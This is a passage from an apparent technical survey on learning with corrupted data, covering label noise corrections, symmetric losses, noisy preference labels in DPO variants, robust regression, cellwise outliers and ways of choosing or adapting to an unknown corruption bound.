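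van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extended the corrected loss to any known corruption that a linear map can undo. They write the corruption as a matrix of probabilities, with a column for each true label and a row for each thing the data might show, and use an inverse of that matrix to correct the loss. One application is partial labels, where an annotator gives a list that always contains the right label but may contain others. Their theory leaves out wrong features and label errors that depend on the input. A more general framework, described on the page *A Theory of Data Corruption*, covers both, but its developers found that loss corrections become harder to design once the corruption goes beyond label noise.

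### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses need no correction if the noise is uniform, meaning that every label flips with the same probability ε. A loss is symmetric if its values on the two labels always add up to the same constant K. An example is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so K is 1. If a model's risk is R, its expected loss on noisy data is

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

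When each label is flipped independently with probability ε, the noisy risk equals ε plus 1 − 2ε times the clean risk. If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. With ε at 0.2, classifiers that make 5% and 10% errors on clean data disagree with 23% and 26% of the noisy labels. The gap shrinks from 5 to 3 percentage points, so detecting it takes more data, but the order is the same. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this preserved order to explain why plain ERM can still learn from randomly flipped labels.

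The same calculation works with m classes. If wrong labels spread evenly over the other m − 1 classes, a symmetric loss preserves the order up to a corrupted share of 1 − 1/m, or 90% for ten classes. Absolute error on predicted probabilities is symmetric, which may be why it did well without reweighting in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

The difficulty with symmetric losses is optimizing them. The losses for the two labels sum to a constant, so if one is convex, the other is concave, and both can be convex only if they are linear. Minimizing the 0–1 loss is computationally hard in many problems, and smooth symmetric losses that level off are not convex.

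Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, worked out what uniform noise does to losses that are not symmetric. The noisy risk is then

(1 − 2ε)[R + λS], with λ = 2ε/(1 − 2ε),

where S is the model's expected loss on labels drawn by coin toss. For a symmetric loss S is the constant K/2, which gives the result above. For the logistic loss S grows as predictions become more confident, so the noise acts as a penalty on confidence. A little noise can even help. If a line separates the two classes perfectly, logistic regression has no finite solution, because larger coefficients always fit better, and a few wrong labels stop the growth. In Lee and Barber's bound for d features, the best share of wrong labels is of order √(d ln n/n), which shrinks as the data grow.

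Uniform noise, where both classes have the same flip rate, is a strong assumption. If positives flip at rate ρ₊ and negatives at rate ρ₋, a symmetric loss gives true positives a weight of 1 − 2ρ₊ and true negatives a weight of 1 − 2ρ₋. For a test that misses 40% of sick patients but gives no false positives, those weights are 0.2 and 1, so errors on sick patients count a fifth as much as errors on healthy ones.

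### Estimating the flip rates

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss that does not use the noise rates. According to the paper, most methods need to know these rates or need something extra to estimate them, such as clean labels, several noisy labels for each example, or further assumptions.

The usual assumption is that the class of some inputs is certain. The observed probability of +1 is ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η, so it equals ρ₋ at an input that is certainly negative and 1 − ρ₊ at one that is certainly positive. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) therefore fits a model of the observed labels and takes its lowest predicted probability of each label as a flip rate. It then weights each example by the clean probability of its observed label divided by the noisy probability. If ρ₋ is 0.1 and ρ₊ is 0.3, a positive label on an input with a 5% true chance of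 being positive gets a weight of 0.05/0.13, or 0.38, whereas trimming might well discard the example.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) also estimates the noise rates first, then trains with a corrected loss. It notes that existing estimators typically require a "perfect" instance of every class. Pictures of digits usually include such instances, but data on which patients will relapse may not. If the clearest negative still has a 5% chance of being positive, the lowest observed probability is 0.13 and the estimate of ρ₋ is too high by 0.03. Imprecise predictions push the estimate the other way, because the lowest of thousands is likely to be one that came out too low.

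Under uniform noise, an upper bound on the noise rate ε is easier to get than the exact rate, and many learning algorithms need only the bound. Diochnos describes how to estimate one from a separate set of examples, using the lowest rate at which any candidate classifier disagrees with the noisy labels. If some candidate is perfect on clean data, it disagrees with a share ε of the labels and every other candidate disagrees with more. If the best candidate has a clean error of 5% and ε is 0.2, the lowest disagreement rate is 0.23, which is still a valid bound. This method relies on the flips being random, so it is consistent with the earlier argument that no sample can reveal an upper bound on ε under arbitrary corruption.

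Other methods try to pick out the wrong labels directly. In *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, Zou and Xia (2026) train classifiers on data that combine, for instance, pictures and text. A network computes a list of numbers for the picture, another for the text and a third for the two together. The method keeps an example if at least one of the lists it treats as reliable for the observed class matches that class better than any other class. The user supplies no flip rate, threshold or clean examples. The theory still assumes that label errors depend only on the true class and that most labels in each observed class are right.

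### When the rates are wrong or depend on the input

An upper bound on the corrupted share is safe as long as it is high enough, but a flip rate can do harm in both directions. Suppose noise is uniform at ε and the user enters r instead. If a is the loss on the true label and b the loss on the other one, the corrected loss averages

[(1 − r − ε)a + (ε − r)b] / (1 − 2r).

In the example with losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and a true noise rate of 0.2, entering a rate of 0.1 gives an average of 0.34, so some of the noise remains. Entering 0.3 gives −0.375. The coefficient of b, the loss on the wrong label, is now negative, so the model can lower the average by raising that loss, which encourages overconfidence. Entering too high a rate does no harm with the 0–1 loss, because *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that correcting this loss for uniform noise only rescales and shifts it,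 so the order of the classifiers stays the same for any entered rate r below one half.

When error rates differ between classes, knowing ε exactly isn't enough to set the right threshold. If half the patients are ill and the test misses 40% of them but makes no other errors, 20% of all labels are wrong. A user who knows this figure but assumes equal rates will keep the threshold at 0.5 instead of lowering it to 0.3. The classifier will then call a patient ill only if the true probability is above 83%.

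Flip rates that vary with the input are harder still. A symmetric loss gives each input x a weight of 1 − 2ε(x), where ε(x) is the flip rate at x. If this rate is below one half everywhere and does not depend on the true class, the noise does not change which label is more likely at any input, and a flexible enough model can learn the right rule. A straight-line boundary may still tilt, because inputs with noisier labels get less weight. If the rate exceeds one half somewhere, more data reinforce the wrong answer there. For example, annotators might mislabel 60% of the pictures of one garment, which makes up a sixth of a collection, and label the rest correctly. A bound of 10% on the corrupted share still holds, but a correction that assumes a uniform rate of 10% uses a rate that is too low for this garment and too high for the others.

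Input-dependent noise can also be benign. Lee and Barber cite work by Cannings, Fan and Samworth on errors that favour the more likely label near the decision boundary. For example, if each patient in a group has a 60% chance of being ill, a doctor who always records the more likely diagnosis will be wrong for about 40% of them. But those labels make the boundary easier to find than the true diagnoses would.

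### Noisy preference labels

Developers of language models face the same problem with preference data, because the annotators who compare answers disagree and make mistakes. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how much training has raised the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

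Robust DPO (rDPO) applies the correction of Natarajan and colleagues to this loss with a single flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. At a flip rate of one half, the formula's denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. At a rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) − m/3, which falls without limit as the margin m grows, so the danger of memorizing wrong labels applies to rDPO too. Another variant, cDPO, uses the flip rate to smooth the labels. At the same rate of 0.2, it treats each choice as 80% certain, and its loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4. This limits overconfidence but does not remove the bias.

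*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several methods on a language model after flipping preferences at random. It gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate, which a real user wouldn't have. Each model's win rate was how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of pairs flipped to 34.5% with 30%. The paper's own method, which weights pairs by their reliability, had win rates of 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

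Undoing every flip would give a win rate of about 50%, so the weights must also have some other effect. They may be correcting mistakes in the original labels, or acting as a useful penalty. The paper's method concentrated its corrections on flipped pairs, while PLC-DPO, a recent competing method with a similar win rate, spread them evenly across flipped and unflipped pairs. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the wrong labels.

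*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the assumption of a uniform rate. It estimates a flip probability for each pair from features such as the lengths of the two answers, and alternates between updating the estimates and training the language model. The estimates start from the model's judgements early in training, before it has memorized the errors. The user doesn't supply a rate, but the data alone aren't enough to interpret the estimates. For example, annotators who often choose the longer answer may be making a mistake, or may like longer answers.

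| Method | Flip rate the user must supply | Assumption about the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | one for each class | depend only on the true class |
| Class weights | one number that combines the two rates | depend only on the true class |
| Symmetric loss | none | uniform, below one half |
| rDPO and cDPO | one | uniform |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | none | predictable from chosen features of each pair |

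### Regression with intact features

The condition that errors must not depend on the features matters even more in regression, where a wrong response can be any number at all. Suppose

y = b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + z,

where the noise z comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 for a share 1 − ε of the examples and from an arbitrary distribution for the rest. The features are intact, and z is independent of them. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, report that Huber's loss then estimates the coefficients with an error of order

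√(p/(n(1 − ε)²)),

and that no method can do better in general. (Their own subject is error bars, which a later section takes up.) The corrupted examples merely reduce the effective sample size from n to n(1 − ε)². The error vanishes as n grows, even if most of the responses are wrong.

If the adversary can also corrupt the features, as in mixture contamination, the smallest possible error is of order √(p/n) + ε, and the ε term does not shrink as n grows. With 10 features, 100,000 examples and ε at 0.2, the formula for label noise alone gives 0.0125 and the formula for mixture contamination gives 0.21, ignoring constants. With a million examples, they give 0.004 and 0.203.

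The case of a single feature shows why intact features and independent errors help so much. Let y = 2x + z, where x is as likely to be negative as positive, and divide each response by its feature:

y/x = 2 + z/x.

Suppose someone adds 1,000 to a fifth of the responses, chosen at random. The ratio of response to x becomes far too high when x is positive and far too low when x is negative. These wrong ratios fall equally on both sides of 2, so the median of all the ratios is still 2. This works for any distribution of errors that is independent of x. If the features are not symmetric around zero, we can use the differences between pairs of examples, because those differences are symmetric.

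Now suppose the adversary looks at x first, and adds 1,000 to the label when x is positive but subtracts 1,000 when x is negative. Every corrupted ratio is then too high. If x and the ordinary noise are both standard normal, the median ratio converges to 2.41 as the number of examples grows. The features are still intact and the corrupted share is the same, but the corruption is no longer independent of x.

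### When wrong responses depend on the features

In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked out how much accuracy can be preserved when the features are intact but the errors in the responses may depend on them. This depends on whether the adversary must corrupt the same share of responses at every input.

To make a slope that is wrong by δ look right at an input x, the adversary must corrupt a share of the responses there that grows with δ|x|. If the share is ε at every input, the adversary can't do this where |x| is large, so those examples reveal the true slope. With one feature, the researchers simply run median regression, which minimizes the average absolute error, on the examples with large |x|. Usual robust practice is to distrust such examples. With many features the method has to examine every direction, and the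 error is of order

√(p/n) + ε/√ln(nε²/p + e).

The second term vanishes as the number of examples grows, but extremely slowly. In the example with 10 features, it is 0.08, and halving it would take more than six trillion examples. The term is smaller if the features have heavier tails, because more examples then have large values.

The best method is too slow to run with many features. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can get the error below order ε. They prove this for algorithms that learn about the data only through averages, including gradient descent, and obtain a similar limit for tests based on low-degree polynomials. Median regression is fast and already reaches an error of √(p/n) + ε.

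If the adversary only has to keep the average share at ε, it can corrupt few responses where |x| is near zero and many where |x| is large. The best possible error is then of order √(p/n) + ε, the same as when the features are corrupted too.

| What may be wrong | Order of the smallest possible error | p = 10, n = 100,000, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| responses, independently of the features | √(p/(n(1 − ε)²)) | 0.0125 |
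| responses, depending on the features, with share ε at every input | √(p/n) + ε/√ln(nε²/p + e) | 0.09 |
| responses, with a share that varies with the features and averages ε | √(p/n) + ε | 0.21 |
| responses and features | √(p/n) + ε | 0.21 |

So knowing that the features are correct is not enough to make the error vanish in practice. A user also needs grounds to believe that whatever spoiled the responses ignored the features. A meter that fails at random meets this condition. One that fails in hot weather doesn't, if temperature is a feature, and neither does a person who chooses which responses to change. (Hostile label flips in classification raise similar questions, which a later section covers.)

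### Leverage points

The last two rows of the table have the same error, but the problem is much easier to solve when the features are intact. Simple convex methods such as median regression work in that case, but they can fail completely when features are corrupted, because of leverage points (examples with extreme feature values).

A small change in slope greatly changes the prediction at a distant x, so an example there strongly affects the fitted line. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) distinguishes vertical outliers, which have ordinary features but a wrong response, from bad leverage points, which have extreme features and lie off the true line. The point at x = 100, y = 0 in the earlier examples is a bad leverage point. An example with extreme features that lies on the true line is very informative, so Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues keep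 such examples when they know the features are correct.

They also give an example in which median regression fails. The clean data have a true slope of zero and a standard normal feature, and the adversary puts all the corrupted examples at one distant point. Suppose 1% of the data lie at x = 100 with a response of 100,000. Each unit of slope reduces the absolute error at that point by 100, which lowers the average loss by 0.01 × 100 = 1, but raises the loss on the clean data by at most 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79. Median regression therefore fits the planted point exactly and returns a slope of 1,000. With a response of a million, the slope would be 10,000.

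Huber's loss fails in the same way. It limits the effect of a large residual, but an example's influence on the slope is the limited residual multiplied by x, which can be arbitrarily large. This is also why Shen and Sanghavi's theorem on iterative trimming requires uncorrupted features. As the previous section showed, Sever can detect points that gain influence this way.

### When single entries are wrong

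So far, a corrupted example could be wrong in every feature. Often only one entry is wrong, such as a patient's weight with a misplaced decimal point. Treating the whole row as corrupted then wastes data, and with many features it can make the bound useless. If each entry is independently wrong with probability c, a row of p entries is clean with probability (1 − c)^p, as *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* (2015) notes. With 20 features and 5% of entries wrong, only 36% of rows are clean, so 64% of examples count as corrupted. With 100 features, an error rate below 1% is enough to corrupt half the rows.

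One remedy is to work with two columns at a time. With 5% of entries wrong, about 90% of rows have correct entries in both columns. The method in the 2015 paper estimates covariances from these pairs of columns and tolerates far more wrong entries than standard robust methods do.

Regression is harder because two properties that seem natural conflict with protection against wrong entries. Doubling every response should double the fitted coefficients, and adding a known linear function of the features to the responses should change the fitted coefficients by exactly that function's coefficients. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) proves an upper limit on the breakdown point of every method with both properties.

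These two properties limit how much feature corruption a method can tolerate. The first requires coefficients of zero when all responses are zero, and the second requires the method to return a plane when the data lie exactly on it. If there are 10 features and an adversary may change a tenth of the entries in each column, it can change one feature in every row. Changing one feature is enough to put a row exactly on any plane whose slopes are all nonzero. The adversary can therefore make the method return any such plane, with slopes as large as it likes.

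*Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) uses a version of least trimmed squares with a penalty term. The method has a breakdown point of about 50%, both for wrong entries in each column and for wrong rows. The paper describes this as the first breakdown result for a regression method designed for wrong entries. An adversary who changes 10% of the entries may still make the coefficients quite wrong.

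The breakdown point can also be a poor guide to accuracy in this setting. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) compares two methods of estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix when individual data entries are wrong. The methods are equally robust in terms of consistency, meaning that their estimates approach the right answer as the data grow, even though one has a breakdown point of 50% and the other breaks down much more easily.

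Wrong entries can also increase the amount of data needed. If 1,000 features vary mainly in a few directions, we can normally estimate their covariance from far fewer than 1,000 examples. *Robust covariance estimation with missing values and cell-wise contamination* (2023) finds that wrong entries may remove this advantage because they add noise in all 1,000 directions. The effect is negligible when few entries are wrong.

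*Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* presents a recent method that protects against both wrong entries and wrong rows in the same dataset. The survey *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) describes progress on covariance estimation, regression and several other tasks, but leaves for future research how to detect wrong entries in tables that mix numbers with categories, as most medical records do.

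## When the bound is too low, too high or missing

Methods that allow for arbitrary errors need a bound ε̃ on the corrupted share, whether the corruption affects labels, whole rows or single entries, and the user may get this bound wrong. Suppose eight of ten readings are clean (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4) and the other two are corrupted, both 100. The clean mean is 0 and the true corrupted share ε is 20%. A trimmed mean discards equally many readings from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. The user discards one reading from each end if the bound is 10%, two if it is 20%, and so on.

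| Bound | Discarded from each end | Estimate | Estimate if the corrupted readings are 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 13 | about 125,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the bound is too low, a corrupted reading remains and the error can be arbitrarily large, whereas a bound that is too high makes the estimate only a little worse and keeps it within the range of the clean readings. Minimizing the trimmed loss, which can discard both readings from the same end, follows the same pattern. The estimate is 11.1 after discarding one reading, exactly 0 after two, and 0.57 or −0.57 after three.

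The asymmetry is this sharp because trimming removes a fixed number of examples. The clipped estimator described earlier is less sensitive to a wrong bound. If the bound equals ε and the standard deviation σ of the clean losses is known, its error is at most about σ√ε. That limit rises to 1.25σ√ε if the bound is either a quarter of ε or four times ε.

### Experiments with loose bounds

Shen and Sanghavi tested how well iterative trimming works when the corrupted share is misstated. They trained a small network on 5% of MNIST with the method's clean share set 5, 10 or 15 percentage points below the true value, so the bound on the corrupted share was too high by the same amount.

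| Correct labels | Kind of error | Accuracy, all data | Bound 5 points too high | 10 points too high | 15 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | systematic | 66.69% | 84.98% | 85.91% | 79.80% |
| 70% | systematic | 80.74% | 89.19% | 89.76% | 88.00% |
| 90% | systematic | 92.35% | 92.68% | 91.10% | 90.62% |
| 30% | random | 80.87% | 84.54% | 80.39% | 68.00% |
| 50% | random | 88.59% | 90.16% | 89.14% | 86.23% |
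| 90% | random | 92.50% | 92.43% | 91.48% | 90.25% |

With 60% correct labels and systematic errors, even the loosest bound gave accuracy 13 points higher than training on all the data. A bound 10 points too high did slightly better than one 5 points too high, perhaps because selection by loss is imperfect and discarding more examples removes more of the wrong labels. With 30% correct labels and random errors, the loosest bound made the method keep only 15% of the data, half as many examples as had correct labels, and its accuracy fell almost 13 points below ERM's.

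A high bound can therefore give worse results than using no robust method. This also happened, on a smaller scale, when 90% of the labels were correct and the bound was 10 or 15 points too high. Trimming could improve the network only slightly, and it removed up to a sixth of the clean examples.

When Shen and Sanghavi selected digits from a mixture of digits and clothing, the effect of setting the bound too high again depended on how much of the data was clean. With 70% digits, the share of digits among the selected images fell from 97% to 83% when the bound went from 5 to 10 points too high. With 80% digits, it stayed above 97% even when the bound was 20 points too high. None of their experiments tested the more dangerous mistake of setting the bound below the true corrupted share.

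Results are similar when label errors occur naturally. Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh (2024, *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables*) ran four methods that take the corrupted share as an input on Food101, a collection of food photographs with some wrong labels. They tried assumed shares of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 1%. Accuracy improved as the assumed share fell and was best at around 3%. Nobody knows the true share, so a cautious user might well have started with 20%.

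### Where a bound can come from

The best source for the bound is an audit. Suppose someone checks 200 training examples drawn at random and finds 6 bad ones, or 3%. If 6% of the whole training set were bad, an audit of this size would find 6 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The audit therefore supports an upper bound just under 6%, with 95% confidence. If it had found no bad examples, the bound would still be 1.5%. A larger audit narrows the gap between the observed rate and the bound. Finding 30 bad examples out of 1,000 gives the same 3% rate but supports a bound of about 4%.

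These figures assume that the auditors recognize every bad example. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to almost 12%. We can estimate how many they catch by hiding known errors among the examples they check, but the result applies only to errors of that kind, not to examples an attacker built to pass inspection.

An overall bound can also hide a much higher corrupted share in a rare class, so a separate audit of that class is worthwhile.

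Shen and Sanghavi suggest cross-validation instead, trying several values and comparing the resulting models on data held out from training. The held-out data usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. As the previous section showed, uniform label noise doesn't change which of two classifiers has the lower expected error, so the comparison still works if there are enough examples. With systematic or hostile errors, the comparison can favour the model that has best learned the errors.

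### Choosing among several bounds

In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022), Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar object to requiring any bound. A bound that is too low may invalidate the result, and one that is too high can make it much less accurate. If the guaranteed error is σ√ε̃, assuming 25% corruption when the true share is 1% makes it five times as large as necessary. Efficient methods for estimating the mean of normal data have an error of order ε̃√ln(1/ε̃), so the same mistake makes the guaranteed error about 14 times as large.

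Their solution is to run the method with several bounds and compare the answers. Let x(b) be the estimate from a candidate bound b, and let f(b) be its guaranteed error, which holds whenever b is at least ε. The function f must not decrease as b grows. The procedure is:

1. Choose a list of candidate bounds and compute x(b) for each.
2. Accept a candidate b if, for every larger candidate c, the distance between x(b) and x(c) is at most f(b) + f(c).
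3. Return the estimate from the smallest accepted candidate.

If b is a valid upper bound on the corrupted share, so is any larger c. The estimates computed with b and c are then within f(b) and f(c) of the truth, where f is the guaranteed error for a given bound, so they differ by at most f(b) + f(c). If they differ by more, b is too low.

Suppose the guaranteed error equals the bound, so f(b) = b, and the true value is 0. The bounds 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give estimates of 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 1.0. The rule allows two estimates to differ by at most the sum of their bounds. The estimates for 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.95, more than the allowed 0.15, so the rule rejects the bound 0.05. The estimate for 0.1 differs from the one for 0.2 by 0.1, within the allowed 0.3, and from the one for 0.4 by 0.25, within the allowed 0.5. The rule therefore picks the bound 0.1 and returns its estimate, 0.05.

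The error is never more than three times what the smallest valid candidate guarantees. Call that candidate a. By the argument above, the rule accepts a, so the candidate b that it picks is no larger than a. If b is smaller than a, the rule has compared the two, and

distance from x(b) to x(a) ≤ f(b) + f(a) ≤ 2f(a).

The distance is zero if b equals a. Since x(a) is within f(a) of the truth, the triangle inequality gives

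distance from x(b) to the truth ≤ 2f(a) + f(a) = 3f(a).

The proof doesn't require the chosen bound to be valid, because an estimate from a bound that is too low can pass the comparisons only if it is close to a good estimate. If the estimate for 0.05 had been 0.19 instead of 1.0, it would have passed all three comparisons, and the rule would have picked a bound that is too low. The error would still have been only 0.19, below the limit of 0.3.

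Jain and colleagues also give a rule with a factor of 2. It takes a ball of radius f(b) around each estimate x(b). Starting with the largest candidate, it adds balls in decreasing order of b as long as they all share a point, then returns any shared point. The truth lies in every ball down to the one for a, so the rule adds that ball before it stops. The returned point and the truth both lie in that ball, so they are at most 2f(a) apart. In the example, the first three balls are intervals that share the range from −0.05 to 0.15, and the fourth runs from 0.95 to 1.05, so the rule stops after three. Finding a shared point can be hard in many dimensions, whereas the factor-3 rule requires only the distances between pairs of estimates.

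No rule that uses only the estimates can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose the candidate bounds are 1 and a tiny number t, again with f(b) = b, and the estimate is 0 for the bound 1 and 1 + t for the bound t. If both bounds are valid, the truth could be 1, and the output of a rule with factor k must be within kt of 1. If only the larger bound is valid, the truth could be −1, and the output must be within k of −1. The same output must meet both conditions, and −1 and 1 are 2 apart, so k + kt must be at least 2. Therefore k must be at least 2/(1 + t), which approaches 2 as t shrinks to 0.

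### What the selection rule needs

The rule doesn't need a tight bound, but the true share must still be below the largest candidate, and the original method must be able to handle that candidate. The list can be short. Halving from 40% until the candidate is below 0.1% takes ten runs. Dividing by 1.1 each time takes 64 runs, but the smallest valid candidate is then at most 10% above the true share, unless the true share is below every candidate.

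A user who already has a fairly good bound may gain nothing from the rule's guarantee. If f(b) = σ√b, the error for 9ε is three times the error for ε, so a bound nine times too high gives as good a guarantee as the factor-3 rule. If f(b) is proportional to b, a bound three times too high does the same. The rule helps most when the share could be anything from a fraction of a percent to 40%.

The rule is a form of Lepski's method, which the statistician Oleg Lepski developed around 1990 for problems such as choosing how much to smooth a curve. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, applied it to the mean of normal data under replacement contamination. The user needs to know only that ε is below about 0.28. For readings with d entries each and a known covariance matrix, the error is of order

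√(d/n) + ε√ln(1/ε).

The first term is the usual sampling error, so there is no point in trying bounds that make the second term negligible by comparison. With 100 entries, 10,000 readings and each candidate bound 0.9 times the previous one, about 22 runs are enough. Each guarantee can fail with some small probability, so Dalalyan and Minasyan enlarge the guarantees slightly so that all of them are likely to hold at once.

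Not knowing ε is a disadvantage even when there is hardly any corruption. If ε shrinks fast enough as the data grow, the version of the estimator that uses ε eventually becomes as accurate as the ordinary mean is on clean data. The adaptive method, which doesn't use ε, loses this property because its error bound is three times as large. The user also can't tell how accurate the result is, because the guarantee 3f(a) depends on the unknown a. The next section discusses the problem this creates for confidence intervals.

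A more serious limitation is that the user must know the error function f, though sometimes a rough first estimate is enough to bound it. Jain and colleagues consider a random network in which each pair of nodes is linked with the same unknown probability, and some nodes have arbitrary links. The error of the estimated probability depends on the probability itself, so they run the method once with the largest bound, use the rough estimate to calculate an upper limit on f, and then apply the selection rule. This works because even the largest bound gives a usable first estimate. It is not possible when f depends on the variance of the clean data and that variance could be anything.

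### Two unknowns at once

Suppose 90% of the readings are 0 and 10% are 21. There are at least two explanations:

- Every genuine reading is 0, and a tenth of the data are fake. The true mean is 0 and σ is 0.
- All the readings are genuine. The true mean is 2.1 and ε is 0.

To keep the error within Cσ√ε + 1, for some constant C, a method must return an estimate between −1 and 1 in the first case and between 1.1 and 3.1 in the second. No method can do this, because the data are the same in both cases. Choosing a larger C doesn't help, because σ√ε is zero in both cases. If we allow an error of 100 instead of 1, replacing 21 with 2,100 makes the task impossible again.

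Jain and colleagues use this pair of distributions to show that no method can adapt to an unknown share and an unknown variance together. A tight bound on either one is enough. If we know the share ε, we can trim that share of the readings from each end. If we know the standard deviation σ, we can repeatedly remove the reading furthest from the mean until the rest vary about as much as clean data should. Both methods achieve the best possible error, which is of order σ√ε. A user who can't bound the share can therefore bound the variance instead, but few people will find the variance easier to judge.

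*Robust and efficient mean estimation* (Minsker and Ndaoud, 2020) nevertheless gives a method that takes neither number as an input. It splits the readings into blocks and gives less weight to the averages of blocks with larger standard deviations, so a block with a wild reading has little effect on the estimate. To choose the number of blocks, it tries 2, 4, 8 and so on until a typical block varies about as much as clean data should.

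The method checks this against a preliminary estimate of σ. To get that estimate, it divides the readings into groups of 100, pairs the readings in each group, averages the differences between paired readings, and takes the median of the group averages. The proof that this works assumes that at most one reading in 400 is bad, so at most a quarter of the groups contain a bad reading. It also assumes that clean readings are on average at least σ/2 from their mean, and that the bad readings are independent of the clean ones.

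Under these conditions, the two explanations above can't both fit the same data. If a genuine cluster sits at a single distant value and all other readings are equal, the condition on the average distance holds only if the cluster contains at least 6.7% of the readings. But at most 0.25% of the readings can be fake, so no cluster is both large enough to be genuine and small enough to be fake. The method therefore handles an unknown variance by assuming a much lower bound on the corrupted share than most users could justify.

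A similar conflict arises in estimating a probability density, as Liu and Gao (2018) showed in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*. The task is to find the density at one point, for example how common incomes close to 50,000 are. A standard method measures the share of readings that fall within a window of width h around the point and divides by h. Under mixture contamination, the squared error is of order

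1/(nh) + h^(2s) + ε²/h²,

where s measures the smoothness of the clean density. The first term is sampling error. The second arises because the density changes across the window, and it grows with h. The third comes from bad readings in the window, which can raise the estimate by up to ε/h, so it shrinks as h grows.

With the best window and plenty of data, the error is of order ε^(s/(s+1)). If ε is 1%, this is 0.1 when s is 1 and 0.046 when s is 2, ignoring constants. When s is known but ε is not, we know how much error a wide window can cause, so we can choose the narrowest window whose estimate agrees with those from all wider windows. When ε is known but s is not, we can choose the widest window whose estimate agrees with those from all narrower windows. In both cases, not knowing one number increases the error by only a logarithmic factor.

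Liu and Gao proved that an estimate of the density at a chosen point cannot adapt when both the density's smoothness and the corrupted share are unknown. A narrow peak at that point could be a real feature of a rough density or a cluster of bad readings added to a smooth one, and we no longer have a trustworthy set of estimates to compare with the others.

This result changes if the bad readings also have a smooth density. They then can't pile up in a very narrow window, so they change the estimate by an amount of order ε whatever the window's width. Lepski's method can then choose the window when the share and the smoothness are unknown, and corruption contributes an error of order ε.

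*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) goes further under a stronger restriction. Clean readings are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix, and each bad reading comes from the same distribution shifted by an arbitrary amount. Every reading is then a centre plus normal noise, and for more than half of the readings that centre is the true mean. With enough data, we can separate the noise from the centres and find the true mean as the centre that most readings share.

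Their algorithm doesn't take ε as an input, works for any ε up to 0.49, and can reach any accuracy with enough readings. With arbitrary corruption, by contrast, an error of order ε would remain however large the sample. But the number of readings needed for an error of τ can grow like 2^(1/τ²), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this factor from 16 to 65,536.

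### Inferring the share from hidden variables

Karakulev and colleagues, who include one of the designers of robust risk minimization, try to infer the share while fitting the model. They assume mixture contamination and a probability model for the clean data, and define the loss ℓᵢ as minus the logarithm of the probability or density p that the model assigns to example i. Each example also has a hidden Bernoulli variable, which is 1 if the example is clean and 0 if it is corrupted. Let πᵢ be the estimated probability that example i is clean. The method alternates between three updates:

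- set the estimated share ε̂ to one minus the average of the πᵢ;
- set each πᵢ so that πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ) = [(1 − ε̂)/ε̂] exp(−ℓᵢ);
- refit the model with the πᵢ as weights.

The second update is Bayes' rule. The odds that an example is clean are the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the example's likelihood under the clean model to its likelihood under the corrupted one. Nobody has a model of the corrupted data, so the method sets the likelihood under corruption to 1 for every example.

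This choice strongly affects the inferred share. The method picks ε to maximize a likelihood to which each example contributes (1 − ε)p + ε. If p is below 1 for every example, the maximum is at ε = 1, which would mean that all the data are corrupted. For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10, a starting share of 20% rises to 39% after one round of the first two updates and 56% after two, and keeps rising towards 100%. If the data were single measurements recorded in a unit about 20 times as large, every density would be about 20 times as high and every loss would fall by about 3. The share would then settle at 21%, close to the one in five examples that looks wrong. The user no longer supplies a share, but the result depends on the units, a problem that a bound on the share was meant to avoid.

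The weights can still be useful even when the estimated share is not. As ε̂ approaches 1, all the weights shrink, but their ratios approach those of exp(−ℓᵢ), the exponential weights from robust risk minimization with λ fixed at 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the fitted model, so an outlier still has little influence. This may explain why the method often performs well in classification, where p is a probability, so it can't exceed 1.

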